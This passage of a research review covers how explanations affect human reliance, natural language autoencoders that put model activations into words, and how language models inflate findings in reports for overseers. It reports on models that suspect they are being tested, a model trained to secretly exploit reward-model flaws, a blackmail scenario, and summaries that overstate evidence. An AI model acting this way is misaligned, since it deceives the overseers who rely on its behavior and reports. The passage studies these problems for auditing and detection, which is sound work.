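| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize that the inputs were corrupted | 30.0% | 15.0% |

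None of the first four differences is statistically significant. The figures are also noisy. In the first two rows, readers who appear to have had the same information scored 41.7% in one experiment and 45.0% in the other. The experiments could have missed a modest benefit, and the results of the fourth were compatible with anything from a small harm to a large gain.

In the placebo experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real explanation, and 3.90 with a placebo explanation written for another week. The real explanation's effect was significant and the placebo's narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, but the two effects did not differ reliably. This is evidence that the presence of a text, rather than its content, raised confidence.

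For the last task, the researchers corrupted the record of earlier weeks, making winter consumption look low and summer consumption look high. The forecasts, SHAP values and explanations were all based on the corrupted figures, so the explanations accurately described a faulty calculation. Readers had to label each forecast reliable or unreliable. With the explanation, they caught half as many corrupted cases as without it.

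They also wrongly flagged fewer normal weeks, under 2% instead of 5%. This suggests that the text made them less willing to raise any alarm, rather than worse at telling the two kinds of week apart, though either change would do the same harm to an overseer who depends on those alarms.

It is not known how far any of this applies to people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models, and the confidence ratings they generate may not behave like human confidence. Each also read explanations written by itself or the other model. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who are easily swayed by fluent text, but they have no data on this. The 2,730 judgments also concern only 60 weeks in one household, so they amount to far fewer than 2,730 independent pieces of evidence.

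Other researchers are checking whether models can replace human readers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares how models and people rank different explanation formats. A model could rank the formats correctly and still misjudge how large their effects are. Models are probably most useful for finding weak texts cheaply before the bank tests the rest on people.

### How many readers a test needs

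Suppose the bank wants to know whether its text lowers the detection of planted errors from 30% to 15%, as in the electricity experiment. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of finding one this large if it exists. With detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version of the report needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.1275)}{0.15^2} \approx 118$$

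independent readings, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% and the 80%. Only readings of corrupted cases count.

Several readings by one officer aren't independent, because a suspicious person tends to be suspicious every time. The usual correction multiplies the required number of readings by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of readings per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, assumed a $\rho$ of 0.20 when planning an experiment with repeated questions. With that value, if each officer sees two corrupted applications among several normal ones, the bank needs 118 × 1.2, or about 142 readings per version. This requires 71 officers per version, or 284 for all four. The bank should also use many different applications, or the result may depend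 on a few easy ones.

Smaller effects take many more readings to detect. Distinguishing 30% from 25% takes almost 1,250 independent readings per version, more than most experiments on explanations have. With fewer readings, a result of "no effect" usually rules out only large effects.

### People follow explained advice more, including when it is wrong

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the human experiment most like the loan case. The researchers gave 320 people short descriptions of real individuals. One group judged whether each person earned above a certain income, and another judged whether each student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

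The explanations did not detectably change people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. But people who read the neutral version followed the predictions more often than people who saw only the predictions. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive version did not increase reliance further, and it made people slower to decide and may have put some of them off.

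*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favorable overall result. Adding written explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people got one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when the advice was split by type of input. But people were no more likely to override wrong advice. They did so 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The gain came from following correct advice more often, which, as in the loan arithmetic above, can raise a score even if readers are no better at spotting mistakes.

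### Physicians with cited answers

Doctors improved much more in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with excerpts from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether the excerpts supported it, and could revise their own answer. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one physician did worse with the assistant, and almost five answers were corrected for every one changed from right to wrong.

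The harm was concentrated in cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the assistant | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted its answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians who were right at first gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases in the lower right cell. These are small numbers. The experimenters also didn't decide which citations looked convincing, so a physician who already doubted her answer may have read the citation more generously. No group saw the assistant's answer without citations, so the 12-point gain reflects the combined effect of the answer and its citations. Still, the experiment is good evidence that experts can benefit from advice with sources, and that expertise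 doesn't protect them when the sources seem to support a mistake.

### Letting readers ask questions

Letting readers ask questions about an explanation might avoid some of these problems. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot helped people recognize what they could not learn from a SHAP chart, but the evidence on decisions is less encouraging. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found that people understood a model better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard of explanations, but both groups clearly relied on the model too much.

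Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, designed a test in which people could make better predictions than the model. The researchers trained the model on too little bicycle rental data, so that it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. The 42 participants had worked in roles involving business decisions and knew the model was imperfect. They practiced on 16 cases with charts and feedback, then made predictions on new cases without help.

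Participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model worked and located 33% of its weak spots, compared with 20% and 17% expected from guessing. Half of them could question a chatbot and half had a fixed list of questions and answers, but there was no measurable difference between the two groups. Because everyone had the charts and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether explanations, practice or common sense about cycling in the wind produced these results. The questions about weak spots would still be worth copying for a bank.

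### Explaining uncertainty

If readers follow wrong advice too readily, telling them where the model is unsure should help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people, who had to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They all saw the system's certainty as a percentage. One group also read why the system was more or less certain, for instance because two documents conflicted. A second group read a justification of the verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

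| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

The explanations had no significant effect on reliance, people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system. The differences in the second row are in the expected direction, but confirming a four-point gap would take over 2,000 independent readings per group.

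The explanations led people to check less. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and 83% of those without an explanation opened all of them, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. The reduced checking did no visible harm in this study, perhaps because most people still opened at least one document.

Villavicencio and colleagues varied where a language model's uncertainty appeared. In their experiment, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, half of whose answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

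Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked on the links provided less often (32% of the time, compared with 56%) and ran fewer web searches. Both they and the people who saw a single score became less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no reliable differences. The three displays differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was calculated, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of where the uncertainty was shown. It does show that adding detail about uncertainty can reduce checking.

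### Predicting what a model will do

The fourth question in the test asks readers what the model would do with a changed input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this question to judge explanations that language models give of their own decisions. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

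$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. All 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

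Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car go straight again.

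The explanations in the electricity experiment had a gain of about 10% by the same formula, since accuracy rose from 53.3% to 57.9%. That is slightly below this range, but with 60 weeks the gain could easily be due to chance. The predictors in both studies were language models, which may extract more from a text than a busy loan officer does. A credit model also can't explain itself in words, so the bank can't get the apparent advantage of self-explanation.

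### Remedies aimed at the reader

Lukassen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having ordinary software check whether an input is unusual compared with the training data. The software would display the result as a separate warning above the explanation, so that fluent prose doesn't obscure it. A loan report might open with "This applicant's income is lower than 99.9% of those the model learned from."

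The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. Participants used the system's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low, so people do react to a short numeric signal. But the researchers had deliberately made high certainty as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so participants were reacting to a figure unrelated to whether the verdict was right. A warning will therefore help only if it appears mostly when something is wrong, and the bank has to check that before it checks the wording.

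More evidence supports making readers commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is one of several *cognitive forcing* techniques, which make people think before they can rely on advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance. However, every physician in the dermatology experiment answered first, and they still abandoned most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. Because no group saw the advice immediately, we can't tell whether answering first made the physicians more resistant to it. An officer who writes down her own estimate before opening the report at least has a record of when the report changed her mind.

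*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the advice, and reports that this makes the combined judgment more accurate. The explanation then can't sway anyone, but an officer who never sees the model's reasons also can't notice when one is based on a typing error.

The remedy with the strongest result is to change what the model writing the explanation is trained to do. Shu and colleagues studied the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read hints from leading language models. Each hint began "Look for…" and pointed to a feature of the text without giving a verdict. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, partly because the hints tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who wrote the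 text.

The researchers then trained a small model on these decisions to predict how people would respond to a given text and hint. They used its predictions to train a language model, giving a higher reward the more likely people were to reach the right answer. In a randomized experiment with new hints, people's accuracy was 63.8%, at least eight percentage points higher than with any alternative, including hints from a model trained to suit people's preferences. A second task, guessing the party behind a political speech, showed a similar gain.

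This is direct evidence that better explanations can improve human decisions. But the method needs thousands of human decisions on cases with known answers, and a bank has to wait years to learn whether a loan defaults. It also scores explanations highly if they lead people to the right answer, even if they don't reflect how any model reached its prediction. A loan officer could make better decisions with these explanations and still not know why the credit model gave 58%, so the bank would have to keep checking them against the attributions.

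## Describing a model's internal activations in words

The bank can check a loan narrative against its SHAP table because both refer to the same features. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to write to applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether that model behaves well only when it seems to be under test. Some of the evidence may be in the model's activations, which are numbers it computes as it processes text. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of layers, with a separate activation at each layer. Unlike the values in the SHAP table, these numbers have no labels to check a text against.

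In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The paper describes a method for turning activations into English, called a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. In an NLA, the compressed version is a few short passages of text.

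### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study, called the *target*. The *verbalizer* is a full copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It does not receive the text that the target was processing. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target without the later layers. It receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

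An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the target has never received an activation in place of a word. Training begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude Opus 4.5 is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain.

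The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each description $z$ into a guess, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. The closer the guess is to $h$, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor learns from the same examples, so both models are reducing the *reconstruction loss*, which is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

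$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

The loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

The denominator is the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. If that loss were 0.50 and the NLA's were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

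### Why a false description can score well

An FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE went up.

A readable description can also be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first half alone. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. A good score therefore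 shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

The two models could even develop a private code. If the verbalizer always wrote "mirror" for activations about loans, the reconstructor would learn to map "mirror" back to loans, and the false word would not make the reconstruction less accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs, which used small models and synthetic texts with known facts. A reconstructor trained separately could make little use of the coded words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so those NLAs seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

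The reconstruction may still rely on very little of the description. Dingeto tested a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of these claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter, but the reconstruction score evidently reflects the gist of a description much more than its details.

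### What the descriptions get right

Training still makes the descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave language models only the descriptions and asked them questions about, for example, the topic of the original text or the target's behavior. Accuracy rose with the FVE for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions went from 83% to 86%.

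Edits to the descriptions give causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

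Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers were rewarded, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, odd answers became more common than after a random change to the activation. But the setup was fragile, and the original behavior was hard to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the activation may not be a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instruction itself would respond to the edit in the same way.

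### When 20% is not a probability

The application closest to the bank auditor's question is detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and used another model to check the 50 descriptions for signs of suspicion. If even one description showed signs, they counted the whole response as showing suspicion.

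Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they pushed the activations toward a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although some of those differences could have been noise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, gives rates of 26% on a set of coding problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% in real conversations. In the destructive-action test, the model's output never expressed any suspicion of being tested.

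These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. As Šekrst and Geld argue, an activation that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would have passed the same checks.

The percentages are also not probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens arbitrary. Suppose each description had an independent 0.5% chance of counting as suspicious. The share of suspicious responses would be

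$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%,$$

and checking 100 tokens instead would raise it to 39% with no change in the model. An auditor can compare two rates if the same procedure produced both, but she can't read either as a degree of belief. To calibrate the measure, someone would need cases in which the model's actual belief was known.

### Right theme, wrong details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

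Researchers call such invented details *confabulation*. The Opus 4.6 NLA's more specific claims were true less often: 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions of a text's last ten tokens and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

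The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude NLAs, even though deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. In four published NLAs, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a language model that read only these descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be informative as a whole even when most of its claims are unreliable.

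These counts cover claims that a judge can check against the text. A true statement about the target's reasoning might count as unsupported, and nobody knows whether false statements about reasoning are more or less common than those about names.

Changing the training helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor's single best guess with a model of all the activations that would fit a description. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for one model and by about 10 points for the other two. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially improved accuracy by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

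### Training a verbalizer on false descriptions

The warm start raises another doubt because it trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses about what an activation contains. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested how much these guesses matter. The experimenters trained one NLA on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had falsified. For example, the false summary of a textile workshop's advertisement included the claim that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages.

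| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text. The second NLA ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were still false. One possible reason is that Claude usually quoted the text's last words correctly, even when told to make everything up. Another NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about those last words, scored 0.67 on reconstruction.

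Training removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When the experimenters ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first eighth of the second stage. But a false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's standard setup for that model. The Opus 4.6 NLA produces far more true claims than even the normal NLA in this experiment, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The finding that text can be almost entirely false and still have a high FVE doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

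### Could the auditor have just read the text?

A true description isn't necessarily useful, because the auditor already has the text that the target read. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything more. *Privileged* information is information that someone can get from a model's internal state but not from prompting it. The paper, first posted in September 2025, predates NLAs and covers two earlier methods. One uses a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, and the other uses an untrained model.

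Earlier studies had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a control in which the same model read the text and saw no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

In a second control, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the recovered text. On most question types, this worked about as well as the trained verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore do well without privileged information, by reconstructing the original text and answering from its own general knowledge.

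To separate what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, the researchers taught the target facts about invented people. The trained verbalizer gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when the facts fit stereotypes about the names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. With made-up countries, foods and games, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people, and it still gave correct answers up to half the time when given the target's activations.

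Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks, so their results don't settle the matter for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing report more favorable evidence. Qwen3-8B judged an author's age group and native language, and the period of a book, better from NLA descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either. The descriptions brought out information that the smaller model couldn't report, but a stronger model wouldn't have needed them.

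The best evidence that NLAs reveal more than the text does comes from a game in which AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA discovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, and agents without one in under 3%. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which the prompts never mentioned. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so the name may have come from its own training rather than from the activations it was describing. Such a description could still help an auditor, but it doesn't prove that the model's activations represented the study when it wrote a particular response.

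Behavior that nobody planted seems harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behavior from ordinary prompts and asked AI agents whether an edit to the prompt would change it. Agents with an NLA did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

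### Reading a sentence about what a model "thinks"

Suppose the auditor of the bank's letter-writing model finds this invented description at one token:

> The model suspects that Mr. Novak's application is a fairness test, so it is softening the refusal.

The description's fluency is not evidence that it is correct, since explanations can raise readers' confidence without making their judgments more accurate. The name is the easiest part to check. If the application came from a Ms. Horak and the description names someone else, the auditor should ignore the name but not necessarily the rest, because themes in these descriptions are correct more often than details.

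She should then read the descriptions at neighboring tokens. A suspicion that appears at eight of ten tokens deserves more attention than one that appears once, although researchers have shown this only for claims about the text. Even a recurring suspicion may reflect an artificial-looking prompt. She can rewrite the application to look more realistic, run the same measurement on real letters, and compare the rates. She should not treat any of these rates as the model's degree of belief.

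The causal claim made with "so" needs separate evidence, because the training does not reward correct accounts of causes. A direct check is to remove whatever makes the application look like a test and see whether the refusals become blunter. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on a model that misstated the range of a code function. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

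An auditor can also test whether a description adds anything by asking a colleague to explain the behavior from the transcript before seeing any descriptions. If the colleague reaches the same explanation, the description has added little. Karvonen and colleagues described four of Anthropic's own case studies to Claude Opus without the NLA's findings, and it could guess the cause each time.

Even if the auditor finds no mention of a test, the model may have suspected one. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat a missing mention as proof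 of innocence. The auditor should therefore record which layer and how many tokens she checked.

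## Writing and checking AI-generated reports for overseers

The bank's auditor may spend weeks examining the letter-writing model, but the board that decides whether to keep using it will read at most a page about it. Boards and regulators are *overseers*, people or bodies responsible for approving, monitoring or stopping an AI system. They rarely see the test results, and a language model may have written the summary they read.

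### From 2,000 trials to one line

Suppose the auditor has the model write refusal letters to 2,000 invented applicants and finds that 3 letters give a false reason for the refusal. On its way to the board, the result might go through these stages:

| Stage | Text | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "3 of 2,000 test letters gave a false reason." | Which applicants got them and what they said |
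| Rate | "0.15% of test letters gave a false reason." | How many letters the auditor tested |
| AI-written summary | "False reasons are very rare." | The rate, and that it comes from a test |
| Line for the board | "The risk from AI-written letters is very low." | What can go wrong |

Replacing the count with a rate seems harmless, since 3 in 2,000 is exactly 0.15%. But 300 in 200,000 is also 0.15%, and the larger test pins down the true rate much better. A 95% range shows the difference. Its upper limit is the failure rate $q$ at which a test of 2,000 letters would produce 3 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time:

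$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{2000}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{2000-k}=0.025.$$

The upper limit is about 0.44%, and a similar calculation gives a lower limit of 0.03%. For 300 failures in 200,000 letters, the range would be only 0.13% to 0.17%.

The phrase "very rare" hides both this range and the scale of use. If the bank sends a million letters, it should expect about 1,500 to give a false reason, and the test can't rule out as many as 4,400. Even if all 2,000 letters had been correct, the upper limit would still be 0.18%, or about 1,800 letters in a million.

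Calling these failures "very rare" can mislead readers in either direction. A reader who goes by the European drug-label scale would underestimate the failure rate, which is 15 times the scale's limit for "very rare." Lay readers tend to overestimate the rates such terms describe, so they may think the failures are far more common than they are.

The range depends on how the auditor ran the test. If she had the model write 20 letters for each of 100 applicants, and all three failures concerned the same applicant, the range should be wider, because she has tested 100 applicants rather than 2,000. If she picked unusually difficult cases, the failure rate in real use may be lower than 0.15%. The board's line also adds a judgment about harm, which the test didn't measure.

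### What language models change when they summarize findings

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding: dropping a number or a word such as "many", moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. A summary would make all three changes if it turned "3 of 2,000 test letters gave a false reason" into "The model gives accurate reasons and is suitable for customers."

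Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Most models added many more, especially when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

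Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The models' odds of including a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) repeat the phrase in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. But a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' rate. Researchers' own summaries therefore need checking too.

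Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary only with its source, so a broad conclusion could still be true. The models they tested are also old now. Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They looked for *smoothing*, where a report's conclusion is stronger than the cited documents support. For each conclusion, a language model searched the documents for evidence for and against it. Another step then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

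On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study, but here about half of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions scored 3 or more. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more that they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain, but comparisons between systems are probably more reliable.

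The researchers then tried two remedies, giving the writer the full text of the documents and instructing it to match its claims to the evidence:

| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

In the original reports, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. They worked mostly from search results, which often leave out a study's limitations. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. A bank should therefore give the summary writer the full test record, not an earlier summary.

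Newer models can also reach the right conclusion but fail to state it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems on 40 research questions that nobody had yet studied. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. But only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly said that the question was unstudied. Most of the others hedged, for example by saying that related work had already done most of the research.

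Asking the systems to state their judgment first helped only a little, because the rest of the answer still blurred it. A fixed template that opened with the system's yes-or-no judgment worked much better. The template then used the system's separate checks of each cited paper to describe what the closest paper left unanswered. With it, 95% of Astra's answers were clear.

Errors in numbers can get through in the same way. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave Claude models a 95% range of 74.97% to 75.03%, supposedly from 2,400 accounts. A correct range would be about 73.3% to 76.7%. The models recognized that the range was far too narrow when they saw it alone, and one called it "mathematically implausible", but they called it "methodologically rigorous" when they had to combine it with other sources.

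### How a model graded an auditing agent's report

In the auditing game from Anthropic's May 2026 paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a model with a hidden motive. Each investigation ended when the agent filed a report that named the root cause of the model's behavior and as many of its odd habits as the agent had found. Another language model then judged the report.

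Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model had learned about flaws in reward models as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the invented Oxford study. Finding many odd habits was not enough. The activation descriptions helped agents find the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. A summary such as "the tool improves audits" would omit this difference.

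The researchers adapted the grading instructions from an earlier study. They thought the old version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause about such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until Opus 4.6 agreed with them, and used the final version for every report.

The researchers had tuned the grader on those 22 reports, so its agreement with their grades is weak evidence about its accuracy on the others. Even if it had matched the researchers on 22 new reports, the upper limit for its error rate would be 15%, by the same method as for the letters. That is large when the success rates being compared are 12 to 15% and under 3%. The new clause may well be fair, but it favors agents that can look inside the model, so the researchers should have checked the final grader on new reports.

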